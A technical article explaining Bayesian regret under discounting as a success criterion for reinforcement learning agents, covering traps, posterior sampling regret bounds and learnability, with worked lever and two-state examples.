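# Bayesian regret with discounting as a success criterion for learning agents

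## Regret, discounting and traps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment it does not fully know and receives a numerical reward at each step. The agent must use the same actions to gather information and collect reward, and it usually earns less than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Regret is this shortfall, and Bayesian regret is its average over a probability distribution of environments the agent might face. Discounting gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, which keeps the total finite over an unending future.

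Researchers mostly use regret to compare algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme states problems of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) in terms of learning theory, also uses it to define success. An agent succeeds if its Bayesian regret goes to zero as the discounting grows weaker. A proof that regret is small guarantees performance, and it also guarantees alignment to the extent that the rewards express what people want. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the main obstacle to such success, which is that some mistakes are irreversible and no algorithm can guarantee to avoid them in an arbitrary unknown environment.

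### Environments, policies and beliefs

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on its history. Together they determine the probability of every possible course of events.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates these terms with a bird that steps on levers to release seeds. Suppose there are two levers, and the reward is 1 for a seed and 0 for no seed. In the left-good environment, the left lever releases a seed with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.5. In the right-good environment, these probabilities are swapped. Two possible policies are "always press left" and "press whichever lever has released a seed more often so far".

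The bird does not know which environment it is in. Its prior, written ζ, is the probability it gives each candidate environment before observing anything, say one half each. Suppose it presses left and a seed falls. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's prior probability by the probability of a seed in that environment, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The left-good environment now has probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. If no seed had fallen, its probability would have been 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. The revised probabilities are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next press.

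### Discounted value and the effective horizon

The normalised value of a policy π in an environment μ is

V(π, μ) = (1−γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the expected value and rₙ for the reward at step n. The discount factor γ is a number below one, and a reward n steps ahead has weight γⁿ. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), and the factor 1−γ in front therefore turns the sum into a weighted average. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value does too. An agent that receives 0.7 at every step has a value of 0.7 whatever the discount factor.

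One can also read γ as the probability that an agent's run continues after each step. The agent's expected total reward then equals the discounted sum, and the run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. Papers such as *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) call this average the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999.

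For γ near one, the steps within the effective horizon carry about 63% of the total weight, so the horizon is not a sharp cut-off. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains a finer measure, the number of steps after which no more than a fraction ε of the weight remains. Under the discounting used above, this is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. All but 1% of the weight falls within the first 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and within the first 46,050 at γ = 0.9999. For γ near one, both measures grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ). Letting γ approach one therefore means judging the agent over ever longer periods, and any fixed number of steps spent on learning becomes a negligible part of the whole.

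### Regret in a single environment

Write Best(μ) for the highest normalised value that any policy attains in μ. The regret of a policy is then

Reg(π, μ) = Best(μ) − V(π, μ).

The benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows the environment's rule but cannot foresee chance events. In the left-good environment, this policy always presses left and averages 0.9 seeds per step. A bird that always presses right averages 0.5 and has a regret of 0.4. Regret measures only avoidable loss, so if neither lever ever released a seed, every policy would have a regret of zero.

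Many authors leave out the factor 1−γ. In *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025), for example, value and regret both increase with γ, because a longer horizon leaves room to collect more reward and to lose more of it. Call the version without the factor total regret. With H for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the conversion is

normalised regret = total regret / H.

Normalised regret goes to zero exactly when total regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than H. Total regret may still grow without limit. If it grows like the square root of H, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses about 100 rewards, a normalised regret of 0.01. The main bound in Kosoy's paper is weaker, with total regret of order H to the power 3/4 and normalised regret of order H to the power −1/4. Ignoring constants, the bound allows a loss of 1,000 rewards over 10,000 steps, a normalised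 regret of 0.1, and only falls to 0.01 at a horizon of 100 million steps.

The lever example shows how regret can vanish. Suppose the bird presses each lever 50 times and then keeps to the one that gave seeds more often. It loses at most 50 × 0.4 = 20 seeds in expectation from the 50 presses of the worse lever. The worse lever might also match or beat the better one in the trial, and the bird may then lose 0.4 seeds on every later step. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far sample averages stray from true ones, limits the probability of such a result to e⁻⁸, about 0.0003. At a horizon of 10,000, the total regret is therefore at most about 21 seeds and the normalised regret about 0.002. At a horizon of 100, the same calculation gives a weaker limit of about 0.2 on normalised regret. If the trial stayed at 50 presses per lever, the risk of a wrong choice would leave a tiny normalised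 regret at every horizon. The trial has to lengthen slowly as γ rises for regret to vanish altogether, which is why theorists let the policy depend on the discount factor.

### Averaging over the prior

Bayesian regret is the average of the regrets in the candidate environments, each weighted by its prior probability:

BR(π) = Σ ζ(μ) · Reg(π, μ).

Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all environments in the class. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, calls a policy that minimizes worst-case regret "minimax optimal". Bayesian and worst-case regret can rank policies differently. A bird that always presses left has a regret of 0 in the left-good environment and 0.4 in the right-good one, so its Bayesian regret is 0.2 under the even prior and its worst-case regret is 0.4. A bird that tosses a fair coin before every press has a regret of 0.2 in both environments,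 so its Bayesian regret is the same but its worst-case regret is half as large.

Bayesian regret never exceeds worst-case regret. Kosoy notes that when N environments are equally likely, worst-case regret is at most N times Bayesian regret, because the regret in each environment has weight 1/N in the average.

Splitting the definition into two sums shows how Bayesian regret relates to ordinary expected value:

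BR(π) = Σ ζ(μ) · Best(μ) − Σ ζ(μ) · V(π, μ).

The first sum, the average of the optimal values, depends on the prior, the environments and the discount factor, but not on the policy π. Only the second sum, the prior-expected value of the policy, changes with π, and any increase in it lowers Bayesian regret by the same amount. The policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is therefore the one with the highest prior-expected value. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes this equivalence in its definition of the Bayes-optimal policy.

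A third way to describe the Bayes-optimal policy is as the ordinary optimal policy for a single large environment, the mixture, in which μ is drawn according to ζ at the start and the agent isn't told which μ was drawn. The two descriptions agree because, as Leike proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, value is linear in such mixtures, so a policy's prior-expected value is its value in the mixture. The policy needs no separate instruction to explore, because the value in the mixture already includes the extra reward the bird can expect later from a press that reveals which lever is better.

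A second lemma in the thesis concerns the best values. The best value in a mixture is at most the average of the best values in its components. The difference between the two,

Σ ζ(μ) · Best(μ) − Best(mixture),

is the lowest Bayesian regret that any policy can reach. One can think of it as the price of not knowing at the outset which environment is the true one. Bayesian regret thus ranks policies exactly as expected value does, and what it adds is a fixed standard, the performance of an agent that had nothing to learn. For the two levers the price falls to zero as γ approaches one. Whether it does so in general depends on what the agent's early mistakes do to its later prospects.

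### Traps and recoverable mistakes

Kosoy makes this precise for Markov decision processes, environments in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. If there are finitely many states and actions, the best normalised value attainable from a state s converges as γ approaches one. The limit, written V⁰(s), is the state's long-run value. An action destroys long-run value if the states it leads to have a lower V⁰, on average, than those the best available action leads to. A trap is a state that the agent enters through such an action and from which the best attainable long-run value is permanently lower. If every course of action ends in the same dead state, no action destroys long-run value, and regret stays at zero.

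A no-traps condition that holds only on average still allows an agent to lose long-run value through bad luck. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever or to a state that gives 0 forever, while the only alternative leads to a state that gives 0.5 forever. Neither action lowers expected long-run value, yet half of all agents that take the first action receive 0 forever. In the post *Dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy uses a stricter no-traps condition, under which all states have the same long-run value, so even bad luck cannot reduce it. Leike's thesis describes a common assumption with a similar effect, which is that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in a finite expected number of steps.

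A recoverable mistake reduces an agent's reward temporarily but doesn't lower its long-run value. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, makes a mistake, earns nothing for 50 steps and then earns 1 per step again. Measured from the mistake, its normalised discounted value is γ⁵⁰ instead of 1. The loss, 1−γ⁵⁰, is at most 50(1−γ), so it shrinks in proportion to 1−γ as the horizon lengthens.

Kosoy gives a general form of this calculation. Let t be the steepest slope, between the current γ and one, of the best value from any state as a function of the discount factor. By the mean value theorem, the best value from a state lies within t(1−γ) of its long-run value, so the best values from two states with the same long-run value differ by at most 2t(1−γ). Here t replaces the 50 steps in the example, and it does not grow as γ approaches one. This bound does not apply to a trap, because the long-run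 values differ.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Normalised cost of 50 steps without reward | Normalised cost of no reward from the next step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.395 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.999999 |

The distinction between traps and recoverable mistakes is sharp only in the limit as γ approaches 1. A detour of 50,000 steps is recoverable under the definition, but an agent that takes it loses about 5% of the attainable value at γ = 0.999999 and more than 99% at γ = 0.9999. For an agent with the shorter horizon, the detour is as bad as a trap.

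### Two environments that no policy can handle

Kosoy's example of a trap has only two states and two actions. The agent starts in state s₁, where it receives reward 1, and receives reward 0 in state s₂. In the a-safe environment, action a keeps the agent in s₁, while action b sends it to s₂, which it can never leave. In the b-safe environment, the two actions swap roles. The agent must take a or b at every step, so it cannot wait or look around first.

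If an agent knew its environment, it would stay in s₁ forever and have a value of 1. In the paper's formal setup, rewards belong to states, so an agent that takes the fatal action immediately still collects the reward for the first step. Its value is 1−γ and its regret is γ.

Let p be the prior probability of the a-safe environment, and let q be the probability with which a policy takes a as its first action. The next state reveals with certainty which environment the agent is in. An agent that is still in s₁ can repeat its action forever at no further cost, and an agent in s₂ can do nothing with what it has learned. The best a policy can do after its first action thus leaves a regret of (1−q)γ in the a-safe environment and qγ in the b-safe one. Its Bayesian regret is

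BR = γ · [p(1−q) + (1−p)q].

This is linear in q, so it is lowest at one of the endpoints. The regret is γ(1−p) if the agent takes a for certain and γp if it takes b for certain, so the lowest possible Bayesian regret is γ min(p, 1−p). This rises towards min(p, 1−p) as γ approaches 1, and it is zero only if p is 0 or 1, when the agent has nothing to learn.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the prior p = 0.4 for a similar pair of environments. With that prior here, the lowest Bayesian regret is 0.396 at γ = 0.99 and 0.39996 at γ = 0.9999. The total expected loss rises from about 40 rewards to about 4,000, roughly in proportion to the horizon.

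For any policy, the regrets in the two environments add up to at least γ, so at least one is γ/2 or more. This is why Kosoy concludes that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses such a pair as its example of a class that is not learnable. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) extends the point to general classes of environments, where worst-case regret is linear because the agent can fall into a trap from which it cannot recover.

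The bird with an even prior was as ignorant as the agent in s₁ with p = 0.5. When it presses the wrong lever, the bird loses 0.4 seeds in expectation and gains some evidence, whereas an agent that takes the wrong action in s₁ gains conclusive evidence but loses every later reward.

Regret is even higher if the agent keeps experimenting. Suppose an agent knows that it is in the a-safe environment, but its algorithm chooses at random between a and b on 1% of its steps. It then takes b with probability 0.005 at each step spent in s₁. Its value is (1−γ)/(1−0.995γ), which at γ = 0.9999 is about 0.02, and its regret is about 0.98. Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret bounds for sufficiently general classes include such random exploration and eventually enter every trap they encounter. Their bounds hold because regret is counted separately for each episode. Either the state resets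 at the start of each episode, or the benchmark for an episode takes the damage from earlier ones as given. The other common way to obtain a bound is to assume that the environment contains no traps.

How much regret is unavoidable also depends on whether the uncertainty is in the prior or in the environment itself. Suppose a single environment replaces the two and begins with a hidden toss of a biased coin, so that a is safe with probability p and b is safe otherwise. An agent that knows this environment knows the coin's bias but not how the coin landed, so the best attainable value falls from 1 to 1 − γ·min(p, 1−p). A policy that starts with the likelier action and repeats it if it proves safe now has zero regret, although it still ends up in s₂ with probability min(p, 1−p), exactly as often as the Bayes-optimal policy does when the same uncertainty is in the prior.

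## Posterior sampling and the bounds on its Bayesian regret

The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret, but an agent can rarely compute it, because it would have to plan for every way future observations might change its beliefs. Posterior sampling takes much less computation. The agent samples one environment from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then samples again. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, so it is often called Thompson sampling, and Malcolm Strens introduced it to reinforcement learning in 2000.

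### The algorithm

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, study episodic problems, in which the environment returns to a starting state after every τ steps. The agent knows the possible states and actions but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. It begins with the prior ζ and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an environment μₖ at random, giving each candidate its current posterior probability.
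2. Compute an optimal policy πₖ for μₖ and follow it until episode k ends.
3. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule, using everything that happened in the episode.

After one seed from the left lever, the bird in the earlier example gives the left-good environment a probability of 0.64. It therefore draws left-good and presses left with probability 0.64, and otherwise presses right. In general, the agent chooses each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal. The agent tries many policies while it is uncertain, and fewer as evidence accumulates. It never considers what an action might reveal, or how much reward it would lose if the drawn environment were the wrong one. Osband and colleagues note that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

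### The drawn environment and the true one

At the start of an episode, the posterior describes the agent's beliefs about the true environment μ, and it is also the distribution from which the agent draws μₖ. Given the history, μ and μₖ therefore have the same distribution. Any function g of the environment has the same expected value for both:

E[g(μ) | history] = E[g(μₖ) | history].

The two environments may still differ in any particular case. The equality holds on average over the prior, as Bayesian regret does.

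For episodic problems, let V(π, μ) be the expected total reward of a policy in one episode and Best(μ) the highest such total. Since πₖ is optimal for μₖ, Best(μₖ) equals V(πₖ, μₖ), and the regret in episode k splits into two parts:

Best(μ) − V(πₖ, μ) = [Best(μ) − Best(μₖ)] + [V(πₖ, μₖ) − V(πₖ, μ)].

Taking g to be Best shows that the first bracket is zero on average. This leaves

E[regret in episode k] = E[V(πₖ, μₖ) − V(πₖ, μ)].

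The right-hand side is a prediction error, the reward πₖ would earn in the drawn environment minus the reward it earns in the true one.

Suppose a bird knows that its old lever releases a seed half the time. A new lever does so with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the two cases are equally likely. If the new lever is good but the bird draws the bad case, it presses the old lever. Its regret is 0.4, and its prediction error is 0 because it knows the old lever's yield. If the new lever is bad but the bird draws the good case, it presses the new lever, expecting 0.9 seeds and getting 0.1 on average. Its regret is again 0.4, and its prediction error is 0.8. Each of these cases has probability one quarter, and regret and prediction error are zero in the other two, so both average 0.2.

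The identity is useful because regret depends on the best policy for an unknown environment, which the agent may never have tried, whereas the prediction error depends only on the policy the agent follows. Following that policy produces the data that correct the prediction.

### The 2013 bound

The theorem of Osband and colleagues limits the expected total regret over T steps to a constant times

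τ · S · √(A · T · log(SAT)).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, τ the episode length and T the total number of steps across all episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior can be any distribution over such environments. For a fixed episode length, regret per step shrinks like 1/√T, apart from the logarithm. The bound is on average regret, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the algorithm may still learn less efficiently in some hard environments.

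The proof breaks the prediction error into errors at single steps. Once the agent has tried an action N times in a state, its estimate of where the action leads is off by an amount of order √(S/N). This changes the predicted reward by at most about τ times that amount, because the total reward in an episode is at most about τ. The sum of 1/√N over n visits to one state-action pair is at most 2√n, and the sum over all SA pairs is at most 2√(SAT). Multiplying τ, √S and √(SAT) gives τS√(AT).

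These error estimates hold only with high probability, so the proof uses the identity again to handle the cases where they fail. The drawn environment is exactly as likely as the true one to fall outside the range that the data make plausible. The agent never computes this range. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) makes the same argument for bandits, which are problems such as the bird's levers in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions and no choice affects later ones.

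Osband and colleagues also used simulations to compare posterior sampling with UCRL2, an algorithm that acts optimally for the most favourable environment that is plausible given its data. One test, RiverSwim, is a chain of six states. Swimming left with the current always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. The other test used random environments with ten states and five actions, drawn from the prior. The table gives total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 simulations.

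| Environment | Posterior sampling | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 68.8 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |

UCRL2 lost between 6 and 34 times as much as posterior sampling. The theorem's bound is of little use for predicting regret at this scale. With the constant from the paper's appendix, the bound for RiverSwim in 20-step episodes is about 318,000 after 10,000 steps, but an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can lose at most 10,000 in that time. The bound drops below an average loss of 1 per step only after about 16.5 million steps.

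The simulations also provide no evidence about irreversible mistakes, because the agent can get back from any state. A swimmer can always turn round, and the prior over random environments gives every transition positive probability.

### What resets do to a trap

The 2013 theorem covers priors over environments with fatal actions, because the environment resets after each episode. The regret of an episode compares two policies from the same starting distribution. The agent returns to that distribution whatever it has done, so no mistake adds more than τ to the regret.

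If the prior over the a-safe and b-safe environments is even and the agent returns to s₁ every 20 steps, it has a one-half chance of sampling the wrong environment in the first episode, moving to s₂ and losing 19 rewards. After that episode, its posterior identifies the fatal action, so it makes no further mistakes. Its expected total regret is 9.5, or about 0.001 per step over 10,000 steps. Without resets, the same mistake loses 9,999 of the 10,000 rewards, and the expected regret per step is about 0.5. This is consistent with the theorem, because a run without resets is a single episode with τ = T, for which the bound exceeds T.

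### Drawing again without resets

Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, replace the fixed episodes with random ones. At every step, with probability 1−γ, the agent draws a new environment from its posterior and adopts a policy that maximises γ-discounted reward in it. Otherwise it keeps its current policy. A stretch between draws lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon. The expected undiscounted reward from one stretch equals the policy's discounted value, because γ is the probability that the stretch survives each step.

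Xu and colleagues treat γ as a setting of the algorithm and measure regret against the best long-run average reward, without discounting. For a run of T steps, they set γ = 1 − √(SA/T) and prove a regret bound of order c · S · √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here c is an upper bound on the reward averaging time, which is the most that an optimal policy's expected total reward, over any number of steps and from any state, can differ from its long-run average reward times the number of steps. With six states and two actions, the rule for γ gives an effective horizon of 100 steps for a run of 120,000 steps and 1,000 for 12 million.

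The rule balances two sources of regret. Planning only as far as the effective horizon adds regret of order c per stretch, and a run has about (1−γ)T stretches. Sampling too seldom leaves the agent with an outdated policy, which adds regret of order SA/(1−γ). At the chosen γ, the first source contributes regret of order c√(SAT) and the second √(SAT). If γ is fixed, regret per step may not approach zero, however long the run.

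To exclude traps, Xu and colleagues assume that the prior contains only weakly communicating environments with a common limit c. In such an environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, except states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. All states therefore have the same long-run value.

An intermediate result in the proof shows why this assumption matters. It bounds the sum of the discounted regrets of all stretches, each measured from the state in which the stretch begins. In the a-safe and b-safe pair, with an even prior and γ = 0.99, an agent that draws the wrong environment has a regret of 99 in its first stretch. Every later stretch begins in s₂, where no policy earns anything, so its regret is zero. The expected sum is 49.5 however long the run, while the expected loss over 10,000 steps is about 5,000. The sum leaves out the reward that the agent loses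 in later stretches because it is already in s₂. It bounds the real loss in the proof only because all states are assumed to have the same long-run value.

Other results for continuing problems need similar assumptions. The bound for UCRL2 is of order D · S · √(AT), where the diameter D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. A trap the agent can never leave makes D infinite. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves sublinear regret for a much wider range of environments, but it gives no rate and requires that an agent that switches to the optimal policy late can still recover most of the value.

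### Regret per unit of information

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced a different kind of proof in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014). For each round of a bandit problem they define the information ratio,

Γ = (expected regret)² / (information gained about which action is optimal).

The information is the expected drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If n actions are equally likely to be best, the entropy is log n, and it is zero once the agent knows which action is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the regret per bit of information.

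Suppose the ratio never exceeds a fixed number G. The regret in a round is then at most the square root of G times the information gained. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these square roots add up over T rounds to at most √(G · T · total information). Every gain is a drop in entropy, as *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) explains, so the total cannot exceed the entropy at the start:

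Bayesian regret over T rounds ≤ √(G · T · initial entropy).

Posterior sampling keeps the ratio low because it chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is optimal. Its expected regret is therefore the average, over actions, of how much an action's predicted reward would rise if the agent learned that the action was best. When this rise is large, the action's reward gives the agent a lot of information about which action is best, so the agent learns quickly when its expected regret is high. With n actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most n/2.

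For the bird's two levers, G is therefore 1 and the initial entropy is log 2, about 0.69, so the Bayesian regret over 10,000 presses is at most about 83 seeds. On the first press, the expected regret is 0.2 and the entropy falls by about 0.10 on average, so the ratio is about 0.4, well below the limit of 1.

The argument fails for a trap because no fixed G exists. Suppose an action's loss includes everything the agent later loses because of it. With an even prior over the a-safe and b-safe environments and an effective horizon H, the first action has an expected loss of about H/2 and yields log 2 of information, so the ratio is about 0.36H². For the levers, the ratio stays at 0.4 however long the horizon is, because a press causes no later loss.

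The argument extends to episodes if we treat each episode as a round and each complete plan as an action. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) does this for an online retailer, with selling seasons as the rounds. Its bound is about 660,000 over 500 seasons, while the simulated regret of posterior sampling averages 109 over the prior. The bound is loose partly because it grows with the number of distinct plans. Ten states and five actions already allow almost ten million plans that depend only on the current state.

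### The sharpest bounds

Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid counting plans by dividing the environments into K groups. The optimal policy for one environment earns at most ε less per episode in any other environment in its group. Identifying the true environment exactly could take unlimited information, but the agent only has to learn which group contains it, and the entropy of the group's identity is at most log K. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) uses the same idea for bandits, where learning a "blurry" version of the truth is enough for low regret.

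The bound is 2λ√(T · log K), plus ε for each episode, plus a constant T₀ independent of T. With finitely many states and actions, the leading term is of order λ√(τSAT), ignoring logarithms. The value diameter λ is the average over the prior of how much the best attainable value varies between states plus the spread of the rewards. λ is at most τ + 1, and if the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps, λ is also at most D + 1, which can be much smaller.

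Besides resets, the proof assumes that the optimal policy of almost every environment visits almost every combination of state and action. An optimal policy that avoids a fatal action violates this condition. According to Moradipari and colleagues, the condition holds, for example, when all policies under consideration occasionally take random actions and every transition has positive probability. The benchmark policy then also makes random mistakes, so regret no longer includes the loss they cause. Moradipari and colleagues also warn that T₀ can be large enough to dominate the bound in practice.

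Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the conditions on the prior. Their bound for the unmodified algorithm, again ignoring logarithms, is of order τ√(SAT) plus a term of order S²Aτ². It holds even for priors under which an observation in one state changes the agent's beliefs about others, and it allows the environment's rules to vary within an episode. For such environments, no algorithm can improve on the leading term under every prior by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

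Compared with the 2013 result, the leading term is smaller by a factor of √S. The older proof controls the errors in all S transition probabilities at once, although predicting a value takes only one weighted average of them. The difficulty is that the drawn environment supplies both the probabilities and the values that serve as weights. Write Pₖ and P for the probabilities in the drawn and the true environment, Vₖ and V for the best values of the next states, and F for the observed frequencies. Goo and Hong split the error as follows:

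(Pₖ − P)Vₖ = (Pₖ − F)Vₖ + (F − P)V + (F − P)(Vₖ − V).

The terms (Pₖ − F)Vₖ and (F − P)V pair each environment with its own values, so the single weighted average is enough. The remaining term still adds a factor of √S, but it contains the difference Vₖ − V. In the proof, the errors and regret already in the calculation limit the variance of this difference, so the extra √S enters only the term S²Aτ². For six states, two actions and 20-step episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, that term is the larger one for the first 8,640 episodes.

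Other recent work uses Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions, to handle environments with continuous states. Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove a bound of order √(T · Γ(T)), where Γ(T) measures the complexity of the model and is not an information ratio. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) obtains sublinear bounds even when the state space is unbounded. Both papers study episodic settings.

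| Work | Order of the bound, without logarithms | What removes traps |
|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | τS√(AT) | Reset after every episode |
| Xu and colleagues | cS√(AT) | Weakly communicating environments with bounded reward averaging time |
| Moradipari and colleagues | λ√(τSAT) + T₀ | Reset after every episode |
| Bayrooti and colleagues | √(T · Γ(T)) | Reset after every episode |
| Goo and Hong | τ√(SAT) + S²Aτ² | Reset after every episode |

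Progress since 2013 has been in how the regret bounds depend on the number of states, the episode length and the form of the prior. None of these bounds limits the loss from a mistake the agent can never undo.

### A safe action that posterior sampling never takes

Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, and no resets. Two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, A gives a reward of 1 at every step, while B destroys the agent, which then receives 0 forever. Under the second, the roles of A and B are swapped. C gives a reward of 0.9 at every step under both hypotheses.

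Posterior sampling never picks C, because C is not optimal under either hypothesis. The agent draws a hypothesis, takes A or B accordingly, and has an even chance of being destroyed. Its value is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its Bayesian regret is 0.5. The Bayes-optimal policy always takes C, because C reveals nothing about which hypothesis is true, so the expected value of trying A or B stays at 0.5, compared with 0.9 for C. Its regret is 0.1 under both hypotheses. None of these figures depends on γ.

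The identity behind the regret bounds still holds here. The agent expects a value of 1 and gets 0.5 on average, and the difference equals its regret. In an episodic problem, the agent would correct its prediction in the next episode, but here it learns of the error only when it can no longer act on it. Resets would also reverse the ranking of the two policies. Posterior sampling would lose half an episode's reward on average and nothing after that, while a policy that always takes C would lose a tenth of the reward in every episode and fall behind after the fifth.

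If C gave a reward of 0.99, the lowest possible Bayesian regret would be 0.01, and posterior sampling would still have 0.5. The ratio between the two grows without limit as C's reward approaches 1. Without C, posterior sampling has at most twice the minimum Bayesian regret. It corresponds to q = p in the earlier formula for the a-safe and b-safe environments, which gives a Bayesian regret of 2γp(1−p). Kosoy's algorithm, which builds on posterior sampling, relies on an advisor to deal with such traps.

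The result also depends on how one writes down the prior. Suppose one adds a third hypothesis, a mixture of the original two in which a hidden fair coin decides whether A or B is fatal. It expresses the same uncertainty as the original pair, but its optimal policy is C. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* makes the general point that posterior sampling mostly follows the Bayes-optimal policy if such a mixture has a high enough prior probability. If the mixture has probability 0.98, the agent takes C after 98% of its draws. But C reveals nothing, so every new draw brings the same 2% chance of a gamble. Given enough draws, the agent almost certainly gambles, and its overall chance of destruction returns to one half. Its discounted value still stays high if it draws only once per effective horizon, because the gamble then usually comes many horizons later.

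### A bandit without traps

Posterior sampling can also do far worse than the Bayes-optimal policy when every mistake is recoverable. In a bandit example from *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, the agent chooses among n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε. One of the other n arms gives 1 and the rest give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Posterior sampling never pulls arm 1, because under every hypothesis some other arm gives more, so it tries the others one by one until it finds the good arm. Over n steps it loses about n/2 in reward, while the Bayes-optimal policy pulls arm 1 throughout and loses εn. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, posterior sampling loses about 50 and the Bayes-optimal policy loses 1.

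Over so short a run, the search loses more reward than it can gain. According to the paper, pulling arm 1 is Bayes-optimal if ε < (1−γ)/(2−γ), which for ε = 0.01 means an effective horizon below 99 steps. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and arm 1 can remain the best choice over much longer horizons. With n = 100, the search loses about 50 rewards and then gains 0.01 per step, so it is worthwhile only at effective horizons above about 5,000 steps. Posterior sampling loses about 50 rewards in total however long it runs, so its normalised regret is at most about 0.005 at γ = 0.9999, compared with 0.01 for an agent that always pulls arm 1. With the fatal actions A and B, the regret of posterior sampling is 0.5 at every discount factor.

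## Learnability as the discount factor approaches one

As the discount factor approaches one, regret goes to zero for an agent that doesn't know which lever is better, but not for an agent that has to guess which of two actions is fatal. The difference is in the set of environments each agent might face. Theorists call such a set a learnable class if a single family of policies can bring regret to zero in every environment in the set.

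### The definition

Let πᵧ be the policy an agent uses when the discount factor is γ. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one πᵧ for each γ, such that for every environment μ in the class

Reg(πᵧ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1.

Learnability means that there is a family of policies πᵧ such that, for every environment μ and every tolerance ε > 0, the regret of πᵧ in μ stays below ε for all γ above some threshold γ₀ < 1. The same γ selects the policy and discounts the rewards.

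This definition fixes the family of policies before the environment, so the same family has to work in every environment in the class. If one could choose the family after seeing the environment, every class would be learnable, because each environment's optimal policy has no regret in that environment. A class with only one environment is therefore always learnable, as Kosoy notes in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even if that environment is full of traps.

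The threshold γ₀ can depend on the environment. Suppose a class contains environments that take 10 steps to explore, 100 steps, 1,000 steps and so on without limit. At any given horizon, an agent has time to learn only some of them, so worst-case regret can stay high at every γ. The class can still be learnable, because the horizon eventually becomes long enough for each environment as γ approaches one. In a finite class, requiring a threshold for each environment is equivalent to requiring one threshold for all of them, because the largest threshold works for every environment.

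The policy may also change with γ, as it must in the lever trial. Kosoy calls the family of policies, one for each γ, a metapolicy. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the term "non-anytime learnability" for learnability that allows the policy to depend on γ.

### Equivalence with vanishing Bayesian regret

The definition involves no prior, but a theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* links it to Bayesian regret. For a countable class and a prior that gives every member positive probability, the Bayesian regret of a family of policies goes to zero if and only if its regret goes to zero in every member.

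Assume first that Bayesian regret goes to zero. It is a sum of terms ζ(μ) · Reg(πᵧ, μ), none of them negative, so no single term can exceed the sum. Dividing by the prior probability gives

Reg(πᵧ, μ) ≤ BR(πᵧ) / ζ(μ).

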